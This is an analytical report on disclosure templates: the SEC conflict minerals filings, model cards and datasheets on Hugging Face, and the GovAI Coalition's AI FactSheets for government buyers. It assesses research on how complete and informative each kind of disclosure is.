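Company filings follow this pattern. The network-equipment company Vistance Networks reported in 2026 that it had used the template "to determine whether any of the necessary conflict minerals" in its 2025 products came from the DRC or neighboring countries. UFP Industries, which mostly makes wood products, described its inquiry in nearly the same words. Both companies' wording closely follows the SEC's description of the duty, so some of this boilerplate began with the regulator.

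Firms that the law doesn't cover also receive the spreadsheet. In an invented scene in ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, an employee of an unlisted manufacturer waves five copies sent by customers and has "no good answers" to any of them.

### What the filings report

In *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, Kim and Davis (2016) analysed every conflict minerals report from the first two years of filing, covering more than 1,300 companies. About 80 per cent of the companies admitted they could not determine where their minerals came from. Only 1 per cent could certify themselves conflict-free beyond reasonable doubt. Companies with more suppliers, or with subsidiaries in many countries, were less likely to declare their products conflict-free. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Conflict minerals and firms' ignorance over their supply chains*, spending more on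 the investigation did not significantly improve a company's chances of doing so.

The number of filers was itself a surprise. The law professor Jeff Schwartz (2015) told Congress that the SEC had expected nearly 6,000.

GAO has followed the filings since then, usually through a random sample each year. Its estimates for 2023 come from 100 filings and have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. The table combines figures from its 2024 report and its reviews of filings for 2015, 2020 and 2022.

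| Year of filing | Companies that filed | Reached a preliminary view on origin | Investigated further but could not determine origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,283 | 49% | 67% |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 58% | 44% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 51% | 53% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 63% | 62% |

The last column is a percentage of the companies that investigated further (94 per cent of filers in 2023), and it shows no steady improvement. The rise in preliminary views since 2015 is statistically significant, and it comes from companies reporting that their minerals may be from the region. In 2023, more companies had a view before investigating than after. A smelter's name is probably enough to give a company "reason to believe" that some of its tantalum is Congolese, but not enough to determine whether it is.

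The filings contain even less about Congress's main concern, which was whether the minerals had benefited armed groups. In 2015, about 97 per cent of the companies that investigated could not say. In GAO's sample for 2023, 15 per cent said they could, and all of them reported that no armed group had benefited.

### What the First Amendment ruling removed

Under the original rule, companies had to describe their search and also identify, in their reports and on their websites, any products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free.'" The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade group, sued. In April 2014, weeks before the first reports were due, a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule but struck down the requirement to describe products this way under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech.

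In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the majority did not accept that the label was a neutral fact, because it would have made companies tell customers that their products were morally tainted, even where the link to an armed group was indirect. The court reached the same result on rehearing in 2015. It held that a compelled disclosure of this kind must relieve the harm it addresses to a "material degree" (quoted in Maciá, 2023, *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*), and that the SEC had not shown that this one would. The AI developer xAI has since made its own compelled-speech claim against California's training-data law.

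The ruling also removed most of the auditing. SEC staff responded that companies need not label their products, and would need an independent audit of their investigation only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". This gave companies a good reason to avoid the phrase. Gibson Dunn (2014) counted four audits among roughly 1,305 filings in the first year, and GAO found seven among 1,017 in 2023. Intel publicly promised to use only conflict-free minerals, and a campaign group praised its conflict-free product line. Yet in its 2016 filing, Intel said it could not describe some of its processors and other products as conflict-free "under the federal securities laws".

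The conflict minerals report thus lost its verdict, the equivalent of the yes-or-no answer in an internal-control report, before the first filings were due. It now mainly describes a procedure, and companies can easily reuse that description every year.

In 2017, after the final judgment, SEC staff went further and said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that skipped the deeper investigation and the longer report. Most companies kept filing it anyway. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End*, attributes this to unclear guidance and an attitude of "if it ain't broke don't fix it". One industry representative told GAO that companies also feared losing business, so customers who keep sending the spreadsheet may now put more pressure on companies to comply than the SEC does.

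### Shared knowledge or a shared excuse

The case for the template is that no router company could do this work alone. It would have to trace hundreds of components through firms it has no contract with and audit smelters worldwide. With a common spreadsheet, a capacitor maker can give every customer the same answer, and one audit of a smelter serves everyone downstream. An estimated 79 per cent of companies filing in 2023 used data from a smelter audit programme. One company told GAO that it had removed from its supply chain every smelter that did not meet the programme's standards. It changed its purchasing by using a list that no single manufacturer could have compiled.

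The information is poor in places, though. Among companies that surveyed suppliers, 42 per cent reported that some had not replied, and 43 per cent of all filers complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Smelters also treat the countries they buy from as commercially sensitive, so some audit programmes give companies only a risk category for each smelter, or one combined list of countries for all of them. As a result, even a complete and accurate spreadsheet may not show where the tantalum was mined.

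Other schemes trace minerals from mine to smelter by having workers bag and tag the ore at approved mines. The campaign group Global Witness reported in 2022 that the most widely used scheme had let ore from unapproved mines, some occupied by armed groups, receive tags from approved ones.

Kim and Davis conclude that firms "simply cannot" be reasonably certain about processes three or more steps away, and do not think companies are using these difficulties as an excuse. Even the US Department of Commerce, which published a list of all known smelters and refiners in 2014, could not determine which of them processed minerals that had financed armed groups. But *Digging for Transparency*, by Amnesty International and Global Witness, examined 100 of the early reports and found that nearly 80 per cent of the companies had failed to check and disclose adequately.

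These findings are compatible, because a company may be unable to find the mine and still do a poor job of asking, or of describing what it learned. More importantly, only 42 per cent of companies in 2023 reported how many of their smelters met the audit programme's standards. Form SD doesn't require this count, but any company that has collected the spreadsheets and checked the names can work it out, and readers could compare it across companies and years. The template did build knowledge of smelters, but much of it stays with the industry body and purchasing departments, while a company can say "could not determine" in its public filing and stop there.

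### Whether anyone acts on the reports

Maciá collected the filings from 2014 to 2016, classified them by how likely the company was to be contributing to the conflict, and compared these ratings with revenues and share returns. Companies whose reports implied a higher risk did better on both than companies whose reports implied a lower one, even though customers and investors were supposed to punish the higher-risk companies. She suggests that readers may have taken an admission of risk as a sign of honesty or of a focus on profit. Perhaps, too, few customers read the reports.

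The results were different for a smaller group of companies that a non-profit organisation had scored on their procedures and commitments. Those with good scores had higher revenues in later quarters. This fits the mortgage-lending case, in which community groups and other expert readers made the data useful, though it doesn't prove that the scores raised revenues.

GAO found no evidence that the rule reduced violence in eastern DRC, and found that violence had spread around small gold mines. These findings are limited evidence about the effect of the documents. GAO measured the rule's effect from July 2010, when Congress passed the law, because companies and governments began reacting at once, but the first filings came almost four years later. GAO also defined the most affected areas partly by a mining ban that the Congolese president imposed in September 2010. The SEC disputed some of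 GAO's findings and methods.

A related complaint is that buyers left the region. A Rwandan minister told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one. The filings give some reason to doubt that this continued. Between 2015 and 2023, the share of companies reporting that their minerals might come from the region rose from 29 to 47 per cent, while the share ruling it out fell from 19 to 15 per cent. These figures don't measure how much metal each company bought.

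### Where the rule stands

The rule is still in force. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* confirms that companies must conduct the country-of-origin inquiry and file Form SD, and that the staff's 2017 promise not to pursue the rest still stands. In January 2026 a House committee voted 30 to 24 for a bill to repeal the requirements, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (2026), and in March the bill joined the list of those awaiting a full House vote.

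In June, leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule. They cited a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance, and argued that the rule drives American firms out of a region where China already dominates mining. The president can order a revision, or a waiver of up to two years, on national security grounds. To end the requirements, he must certify that armed groups no longer benefit from the trade. In June 2024, UN experts reported that armed groups still controlled the minerals trade in part of North Kivu, an eastern province.

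GAO's 2024 report was the last one the law required, so the yearly count of companies that can trace their minerals may end even if the filings continue.

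## Model cards and datasheets as voluntary templates

Researchers proposed the two best-known templates for AI documentation, datasheets and model cards, in 2018 and hoped that developers would fill them in voluntarily. Neither began with a disclosure mandate behind it, unlike the conflict minerals spreadsheet, which manufacturers send out because a law makes them ask where their metal came from. A datasheet is a structured set of answers about how a dataset was made, what it contains and how others should use it. A model card is a short structured document on an AI model's purpose, performance, limits and training.

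A popular website for sharing models later made the model card its standard format for documenting them, so researchers can measure what people disclose when they have a template but nobody enforces it.

### The datasheet

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Their questions follow the life of a dataset in seven groups:

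- **Motivation:** why the creators made the dataset, and who paid for it.
- **Composition:** what each item represents, how many there are, what errors they contain, and whether anyone could identify a person from them.
- **Collection:** how and when the creators gathered the data, what they paid the workers, and whether the people described in it consented.
- **Preprocessing:** how the creators cleaned and labelled the data, and whether they kept the original.
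- **Uses:** what others have done with the dataset, and what nobody should do with it.
- **Distribution:** who can have it, and under what licence.
- **Maintenance:** whom to contact, and whether corrections will follow.

The answers help other researchers choose suitable data, but Gebru and colleagues also wanted the questions to change how people make datasets. They advise creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still ask for consent or sample differently. For the same reason, they oppose automating the answers, and they worded the questions to discourage a plain yes or no.

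Gebru and colleagues tested drafts of their datasheet questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. One draft had a separate section on legal and ethical matters, which the teams tended to avoid, so the researchers moved its questions into the other sections. On advice from outside lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead. An engineer can report whether people received notice of the data collection without deciding whether it was legal.

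Some answers in a datasheet can be much more informative than others. The datasheet for *The German Commons* (2025) describes 154 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of openly licensed German text. The creators list six processing steps, including the removal of duplicate paragraphs and personal information, and link to the software, so an outsider could check their work. Asked whether the process achieved the dataset's purpose, they write that it "successfully addresses the identified gap", which almost any dataset's creators could say.

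### The model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a document of one or two pages to accompany trained models. Their main concern was that a model can work well on average but badly for some people. In earlier research by Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, three commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs were almost perfect for lighter-skinned men but had error rates of up to 33 per cent for darker-skinned women. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference. A model card should therefore give separate results for different groups and for combinations of them, such as older men.

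The table lists the card's nine sections and summarizes the sample card that Mitchell and colleagues wrote for a smile-detection model.

| Section | What the author should give | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos or adding cartoon smiles; unsuitable for detecting emotions |
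| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect results | Age and gender tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting also relevant |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, cut-off points, uncertainty | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, and reasons for choosing them | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise a minimum | A different part of CelebA |
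| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Error rates by age and gender |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps to reduce them | Photos show public figures; no new information inferred |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice | No data on race or skin type; only two gender categories |

The results by group are the most useful part of this card. The model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. That matters little in an app that finds cheerful holiday photos, but a developer planning a more serious use would want to know. A second sample card covers a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The model's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already discovered, and the card shows that a later version did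 better.

The sample cards also show how easily an author can give an answer with little detail. The smile detector's entry on ethics is two short sentences, and the toxicity card describes its training data as proprietary. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that some companies would keep training data secret, and asked those companies for basic facts about the groups the data covers. They also gave ethics its own section, an arrangement product teams had avoided in the draft datasheet.

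"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists an ambitious range of intended readers, including software developers, companies choosing a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy. But it says that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and that cards are unlikely to be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones any time soon. It also recommends outside audits.

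### How Hugging Face made the card a default

Hugging Face is the largest open repository of AI models. Each model has its own folder, and the site shows the folder's README file (the usual place for a software project's instructions) under the label "Model Card". The company's guidance page, *Model Cards*, cites Mitchell and colleagues and asks authors to describe the model, its intended uses, limitations and training. The company also supplies a blank template, an annotated copy and a tool for people who don't program. But *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) points out that the company did not check what authors wrote.

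The Hugging Face version adds sections on environmental impact and on how to start using the model, but it calls for less detail on training data. Mitchell and colleagues ideally wanted as much detail on training data as on test data, whereas Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* calls for "1-2 sentences", preferably with a link to a dataset card. The dataset card is the site's shorter version of the datasheet, with 17 subsections instead of several dozen questions.

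Official bodies and companies have since borrowed the form. US rules began to require similar facts about predictive tools in certified health software. AI developers adapted the name for system cards, which are long reports, mostly on safety tests, published with new models. While the EU AI Act was still a draft, *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) proposed cards with fields that matched duties in the draft, such as describing data sources and disclosing copyrighted data.

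A consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also drafted templates for datasets and models, which may become an international standard. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) proposes keeping these templates current by regularly comparing them with what authors on Hugging Face write. This would help a slow standards process keep up with new kinds of model. It could also turn those authors' habits into the standard, much as Edelman described employers' practices becoming the standard under discrimination law. If most authors skip a section, a template based on common practice may lose it. Bajcsy and Keyrouz would keep people in charge of each revision, so the outcome would depend on whether those people see a rarely used field as unnecessary or neglected.

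### What the cards contain

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of which model card sections authors fill in, but its data are now four years old. Of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, 32,111 had a card. The paper reports this share as 44.2 per cent, although its counts give 42.8 per cent. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of all downloads.

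The researchers then used software to search the cards for keywords belonging to each section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were also longer, averaging 521 words against 191 for all cards. The gap between sections was widening, as authors filled in the training section more often over time and most of the others less often. Environmental impact was an exception because software was helping to fill it in. Of the 639 cards with that section, 542 contained text generated by tools that also train the model and track its carbon emissions. Gebru and colleagues had good reasons to oppose automated answers to questions that call for reflection, but a program that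 has just trained a model is a good source for how much energy the training used.

The original proposal centred on evaluation, which is where the cards fall furthest short. Liang and colleagues' software found performance results in only 26.9 per cent of completed evaluation sections, or about 4 per cent of all cards. The software may have missed some results, but those it found were mostly overall scores, with no breakdown by group.

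Limitations sections contained a lot of boilerplate. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2 per cent of the completed sections included a disclaimer, such as that the model was "not intended for production". Other authors warned that their model might have inherited biases from the model it was built on, a warning that applies to almost any model built on another. Such warnings, like the risk factors in a 10-K, may protect the author more than they inform the reader.

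Hugging Face has grown about thirtyfold since then, to 2,305,649 models on 22 December 2025 by Bajcsy and Keyrouz's count. The table lists their figure beside Liang and colleagues' and an earlier one from *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023).

| Count | Date | Models | Share with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
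| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 55,280 | 39.6% (non-empty cards) |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 74,970 | 42.8% (cards) |
| Bajcsy and Keyrouz | December 2025 | 2,305,649 | 67.3% (any README file) |

The rise may overstate how much is being documented, because a README file need not contain much. Leaving aside words such as "the" and "of", the two most common words across 1.6 million of these files were "information" and "needed", and "optional" came fourth, probably because many authors uploaded the template without replacing its placeholder text. Bajcsy and Keyrouz did not count completed sections, so their figures do not show whether authors now write about limitations more often than they did in 2022.

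### Dataset cards

Dataset documentation follows the same pattern. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023, of which 7,433 had a card with content and 6,578 had an empty one. The documented datasets accounted for 95 per cent of downloads.

Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 per cent had text in all five main sections of the template, compared with 7.9 per cent of those that nobody had downloaded. But even in the top 100, only 2.1 per cent of the text was about social impact, biases and other limitations, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure took up about 70 per cent.

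Yang and colleagues also asked five people to give 150 cards scores out of five. Descriptions of the dataset scored highest, at 2.92. Explanations of how the creators had processed the data scored 1.21, and guidance on using it scored 1.14. The template had no place for a section on usage, but the people who wrote a third of all cards added one.

### What a count of filled sections can show

A computer can count the blanks in thousands of cards at once, but the count is a poorer guide to what readers have lost. Most models on Hugging Face are experiments that hardly anyone uses, and in early 2024, 71 per cent had no downloads. A missing card matters little for these. A blank may also be misleading because the author has put the information elsewhere. Bhat and colleagues found that 45 of the 132 documents they read linked to an academic paper without summarising it, although often the paper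 lacked the information too.

The opposite error, counting a section as filled when it contains almost no information, is more serious. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues looked for such sections by reading 378 model cards by hand. Nearly a third of the cards had a heading for intended use with nothing under it, and more than a fifth had content under "model details" that did not belong there. Only 0.3 per cent had a section on ethical considerations. Three months later, Liang and colleagues found limitations sections in 17.4 per cent of cards, but they searched by keyword and for a broader subject. Published fill rates therefore depend heavily on how researchers define a section.

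Bhat and colleagues tried to score how well each document covered its subject, but they could not agree reliably on the scores. They instead asked 22 yes-or-no questions about whether a topic appeared at all. Even on this easier test, 18 of the 22 topics each appeared in fewer than half of the documents. About a third of the documents mentioned uses to avoid, and about a third mentioned bias or ethics. Fewer than a tenth described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, or gave any measurements.

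Their examples show what the yes-or-no answers conceal. One card described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a widely used language model). This earned a yes for describing the model's intended input, though a reader could not tell whether the model would cope with news, social media or transcribed speech. The chip company Nvidia earned the same yes for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images. Its card gives the exact image size and warns that the model may miss objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20 per cent hidden. A developer fitting cameras in a shop could act on that warning. Measuring completeness doesn't distinguish between the two cards, although Nvidia's is much more specific.

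Counting also doesn't show whether a statement is true. Dataset users can test some claims against the data, but when a model's training data is secret, outsiders usually have to trust what the author says.

### Why authors leave sections blank

Authors leave some sections blank partly because they are hard to write. In a Hugging Face survey, people who write and read model cards considered the section on bias, risks and limitations the most challenging, and it was the section readers looked at second. An author can copy training settings from a file in a minute, but finding out whether a model works worse for older men requires suitable test data and a new experiment. Gebru and colleagues add that datasheets take time and can expose a company to legal risk, for example by revealing proprietary information. When a section is optional, a company can avoid that risk by leaving it blank.

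Calling a document a model card does little to make it more informative. On average, the 50 Hugging Face cards that Bhat and colleagues read contained about as much information as ordinary README files on the software-sharing site GitHub whose authors had never mentioned model cards. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. Cards from companies and from GitHub authors who had chosen the format themselves covered more. These authors may already have cared more about documentation, or their employers may have required it.

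Bhat and colleagues then tested whether better software would help. They built DocML, a tool that shows the template beside the code while a data scientist works. It explains each section, links to good examples and warns the author about empty sections before exporting the card. Sixteen data scientists each spent about an hour choosing a model, building another and updating a poor-quality card. All had heard about the model card proposal beforehand, but only eight were given DocML.

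Three of those eight wrote about ethics, for example by pointing out that the model used data on race, while none of the other eight did. This suggests that a reminder at the right moment works better than general advice, but the numbers are tiny. A technical fault also kept one of the three from opening the tool until the end of the second task.

In the experiment, DocML encouraged people to fill in neglected sections of the card, but it did not help them notice errors in existing sections. The researchers had planted three errors where the card contradicted the code. Thirteen of the sixteen participants corrected one, three corrected two, and nobody corrected all three. The group with DocML did no better than the group without it.

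### What readers want to know

Hugging Face users can post questions on a model's page, and these questions offer rare evidence of what readers looked for and didn't find. In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2025) collected 11,278 discussions containing questions, posted between May 2022 and January 2024. More than a quarter were still open with no reply. When someone did reply, they usually did so within a day.

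They took a random sample of 419 questions and checked whether each belonged in one of the fields that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. Of these, 178 (42.5 per cent) did, including questions about the licence, the training data and the longest text the model could handle. A standard card would probably answer at most that share, because its author might leave a field blank or omit the detail a user wants. In 22 cases, the card already contained the answer when the user asked.

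Many of the remaining questions were about things the template does not cover. Users asked 82 times how to load or run the model or what to type into it, and 19 times what memory or hardware it needed. Another 41 questions were about particular errors, which no card could have covered in advance. Toma and colleagues recommend adding sections on usage and hardware.

None of the 178 questions belonged under ethical considerations or caveats, and only one asked how the model performed for a combination of groups. The people who post on Hugging Face are mostly trying to get a model to work. They are unlikely to speak for a job applicant whom the model later rejects, and the applicant would rarely know which model was used. Authors hear from the people who post, which helps explain why authors describe training at length and leave ethics blank. The lack of questions about ethics or caveats also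 complicates the survey finding that readers turn to the limitations section second. Readers may look at that section without wanting to know more, or they may have told Hugging Face what they thought they should do rather than what they do.

### Whether a better card attracts users

One respondent to Hugging Face's survey said of model cards, "If you don't write one, nobody will use your model." Download figures seem consistent with this, but popularity could equally lead to documentation, since a team with a successful model has more reason to document it and more people asking it to. Hugging Face also used its templates to generate cards for the 200 most downloaded models, which may account for part of the link between cards and downloads.

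Liang and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether adding model cards affects downloads. They chose 42 fairly popular models with little or no documentation, and one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each, taking about 40 minutes per card. They compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

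Weekly downloads rose by 29 per cent for the 16 models in the second batch (95 per cent confidence interval about 11 to 48 per cent), while the comparison models showed no significant change. For the 26 models in the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, almost exactly as much as for the comparison models. The researchers suggest that the US Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and the comparison models were exposed to it too. With so few models, one or two that happened to become popular could have produced the rise in the second batch.

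Bajcsy and Keyrouz measured how many words each model's README file shared with the NIST consortium's templates. In two samples covering a wide range of popularity, models whose files shared more words tended to rank higher for downloads, but the correlations were weak (0.31 and 0.33). Among 39 of the most popular models, they found no correlation. Shared vocabulary is a crude measure of documentation quality, because a blank template would score fairly well.

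### The case for and against voluntary cards

The case for cards is strongest when the reader is another developer. A card takes less than an hour to write, could answer up to two-fifths of the questions users now post, and already exists for most of the models and datasets that people download. The best cards, such as Nvidia's, contain warnings that could prevent a bad purchase or a dangerous installation. Even blank sections are of some use, because a company choosing between two models can see which developer has published test results and ask the other for them.

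Voluntary cards have done much less for oversight. Authors most often skip the fields that would help an outsider judge harm, and years of encouragement from Hugging Face, the largest site in the field, did not change that. Its *Building a model card* tells developers that the card is arguably as important as the model files, yet an author can upload a model without writing a word. Studies of downloads and user questions cover only readers who come to the site, and they offer no evidence that anything in a card has led to a regulator's investigation or a remedy for an affected person.

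Making the templates compulsory would give people a reason to complete them, but would not by itself make the answers specific. Gebru and colleagues' experience with product teams suggests that any compulsory version could be improved with little effort by asking for facts instead of legal judgments and putting the awkward questions next to the routine ones. Reporting results by group would take more work, because somebody has to run the tests.

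## Fact sheets that AI vendors complete for government buyers

A buyer has more power over a developer than a website that hosts models for free does, because the buyer can refuse to pay until the developer answers its questions. US cities and counties get most of their AI from private vendors and often know little about it. In 2023, staff in San José, California, asked vendors how their products handled privacy and data, and the vendors were reluctant to say, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. Other governments had the same problem, and that November about fifty agencies met and formed the GovAI Coalition, which writes shared AI policies, contracts and forms for state and local governments. Andrews (2026), in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*, reports that it has more than 900 member agencies.

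The coalition's best-known form is the AI FactSheet, which the government buyers wrote and a vendor completes for each product. No law requires it, but an agency can demand one when it invites bids, and the coalition's standard contract terms require the vendor to submit a sheet and keep it up to date.

### What the form asks

The first version, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, adapts a template from IBM's researchers and has 23 fields. Two are for the names of the vendor and the system, and the others cover the system's purpose, training data, test data, performance, biases, updates, accessibility to disabled people and the conditions in which it works badly. In one field, the vendor states whether anybody has studied the system's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency can see the study. A later version, the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, adds a field for data-protection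 standards and certificates.

Vendors answer in free text, and most fields contain several questions. The performance field, for example, has questions about which measures the vendor uses, how well the system currently scores on them, and how a customer can monitor it after installation.

The coalition attached a completed example for a fictitious company that sells software for classifying sounds. Its best answers are specific enough to check. The company names its training dataset, Google's AudioSet, and explains how it divided the data between training and testing. It gives three performance scores and admits that nobody has evaluated the bias that might come from having mostly voice and music in the data. Other answers are filler, such as the company's statement that it tested its system in "X,Y,Z conditions". To explain how a city can report problems, the company describes a web portal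 that shows the system's "impact on transit performance", which has nothing to do with classifying sounds and was probably left over from another product's form.

### The registry of completed sheets

The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) compares the FactSheet to the nutrition label on food. The agency official who reviews AI reads it to decide whether a product meets the agency's needs, and staff can compare vendors in a registry of completed sheets.

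The GovAI Coalition first planned a registry that only agencies could see. Its slides from January 2024, *Government AI Coalition* (2024), show vendors' fact sheets alongside reviews by agencies that had used the products. By June the registry was a spreadsheet, still closed to outsiders, and the coalition was celebrating its first 13 vendors (GovAI Coalition, 2024). It has since published many of the sheets in a searchable form, though some remain restricted.

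Fewer vendors have submitted sheets than the coalition hoped. Its targets were 100 sheets by September 2024 and 200 by March 2025. In August 2025, when it had more than 850 member agencies, the GovAI Coalition (2025) reported "50+". Some vendors may have completed a sheet for one customer without sending it to the registry. It is also unclear how much pressure vendors face to submit one. According to the study described below, vendors that want to join must first complete a sheet, but the coalition's *Join the Coalition* page only encourages them to submit one.

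### What 39 completed sheets contain

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 fact sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, including restricted ones. It also draws on 60- to 90-minute interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Two of the researchers, both experts in evaluating AI, separately scored the sheets on four subjects: use and its limits, governance, training data, and testing. They then settled their disagreements. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, and gave one point for little or no relevant information, two for partial information and three for substantive information.

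Vendors did best on use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score. Many explained clearly what the product was for, such as helping staff process building permits or finding neglected properties. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score, 10 got the middle one and only 7 got the top one. On governance, many vendors left fields blank, gave broken links or described their processes as still "in progress".

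The fact sheets were weakest on performance. Of the 39 sheets, 21 gave no results, and none got the top score. Vendors who gave results usually described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". None used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same test.

One vendor described its training data as "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", a description that would fit almost any chatbot. Another gave a figure, "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer cannot tell from it what questions the vendor asked, how many there were, or who judged the answers. If the test consisted of simple questions about office opening hours, 90 per cent would be a poor score.

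Suppose a city wants software that checks permit applications for missing documents. In a usable answer, the vendor might explain that it trained the software on 40,000 applications filed in three named cities between 2018 and 2023. It then tested the software on 2,000 applications from a fourth city, where it failed to flag 6 per cent of the missing documents in typed applications and 19 per cent in handwritten ones. A city that still receives many handwritten applications would know to worry about the higher error rate, and could repeat the test on its own files. A competitor could not learn how to build the product from this invented answer.

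The rubric is not especially demanding, so an impossible standard doesn't explain the low scores. Kuehnert and colleagues print a top-scoring answer about training data from a company that sells a writing assistant. The company says it trains on a random sample of text from free personal accounts, after removing identifying details. A city can infer that text from staff with business accounts is probably not used for training, but the answer gives no dates, amounts or languages.

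### Three purposes for one document

The interviews help explain why the answers are so thin. People wanted the sheet to do three different jobs.

Many vendors saw the fact sheet as marketing. One hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, and another wanted to show how its product differed from the competition. In their answers, vendors promised to "revolutionize government operations" or offer "tireless, and patient support". When asked about performance, one vendor reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 per cent. That figure is useful to a manager with a backlog of reports, but it doesn't measure their accuracy. Some officials wanted this kind of information too. A finance specialist in a small city wanted to know "how does it solve the problem?" and did not care how the AI worked.

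Agencies also wanted to assess quality, the coalition's official purpose. They asked about bias, the origin of the training data, and whether the vendor would train its system on the city's records. Most of the vendors supported more rigorous evaluation in principle, because it could distinguish good products from bad ones.

Finally, vendors and government buyers used the sheet to begin a working relationship. A city privacy specialist said one vendor gave an imperfect but honest answer because it "felt safe in the relationship with us" and knew the question was not a trap.

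A public document can't easily do all three jobs. Assessment depends on the vendor admitting where its product fails, which it is unlikely to do in a sales brochure. The privacy specialist's vendor was candid with one customer it trusted, but anyone can read a public registry. Closing the registry may not solve the problem, because US public-records laws let anyone request documents that a government holds. One vendor complained that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act, and that an answer "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not disclose its methods because "that's our edge".

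The GovAI Coalition has the same conflict in its own structure. Its Industry Relations Committee helps vendors share what they offer and also helps agencies choose products that meet their needs, according to the coalition's *Committees & Working Groups* page.

Some vendors could not answer questions about training data. Many build their products on a general model such as GPT-4 and have never seen the data used to train it. Several people suggested letting vendors pick the underlying model from a standard list. This would make the form quicker to complete, but a city would learn about the training data only if the model's developer had disclosed it.

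### Whether the sheet works as a way to start questioning

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should treat the sheet as the start of a conversation, not as an assessment. An agency would ask the vendor what a vague answer meant, and learn more as the vendor came to trust the agency. For the assessment, the agency would need independent audits, trials or its own tests. The researchers also advise the coalition not to award quality certificates based on the sheets alone. Ravit Dotan, one of the researchers, similarly tells agencies in TechBetter's *New research* to judge a sheet by whether it is informative enough to start a conversation.

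The scores strongly support the negative half of this argument. Two specialists could not interpret most vendors' claims about performance, so a purchasing officer is unlikely to be able to.

There is much less evidence that the sheet works as a conversation starter. Most of it comes from interviews, and the privacy specialist's story is the clearest case. The researchers also quote a vendor who wrote that results "totally depend on the use case", and another who managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". They suggest that an agency could ask what the human review involves, but they don't report that any agency did. A blank box could prompt a follow-up question just as well, so almost any sheet would count as a conversation starter by this standard. Asking follow-up questions also takes expertise, and people on both sides acknowledged that agencies may not have enough to interpret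 detailed technical answers.

The researchers probably underestimate how much the form itself contributes to the uneven answers. They attribute the unevenness to legal risk, competition and vendors' limited knowledge of their own systems, and argue that a flaw in the template is not the best explanation. Yet 18 of the 21 sheets without performance results named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. One would expect this from a single box containing three questions, because a vendor can answer the easiest and the box still looks full. The coalition's own reviewers mainly check for completeness, so they would probably accept such an answer.

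Separate boxes for the measure, the score, the test data and the date would make a missing number obvious. Vendors have good reason to hide their methods from competitors, but less reason to hide their error rates. They might still enter a flattering figure from an easy test, and nobody has compared forms with and without separate boxes. An organisation that already has the vendors' attention could run that comparison at little expense.

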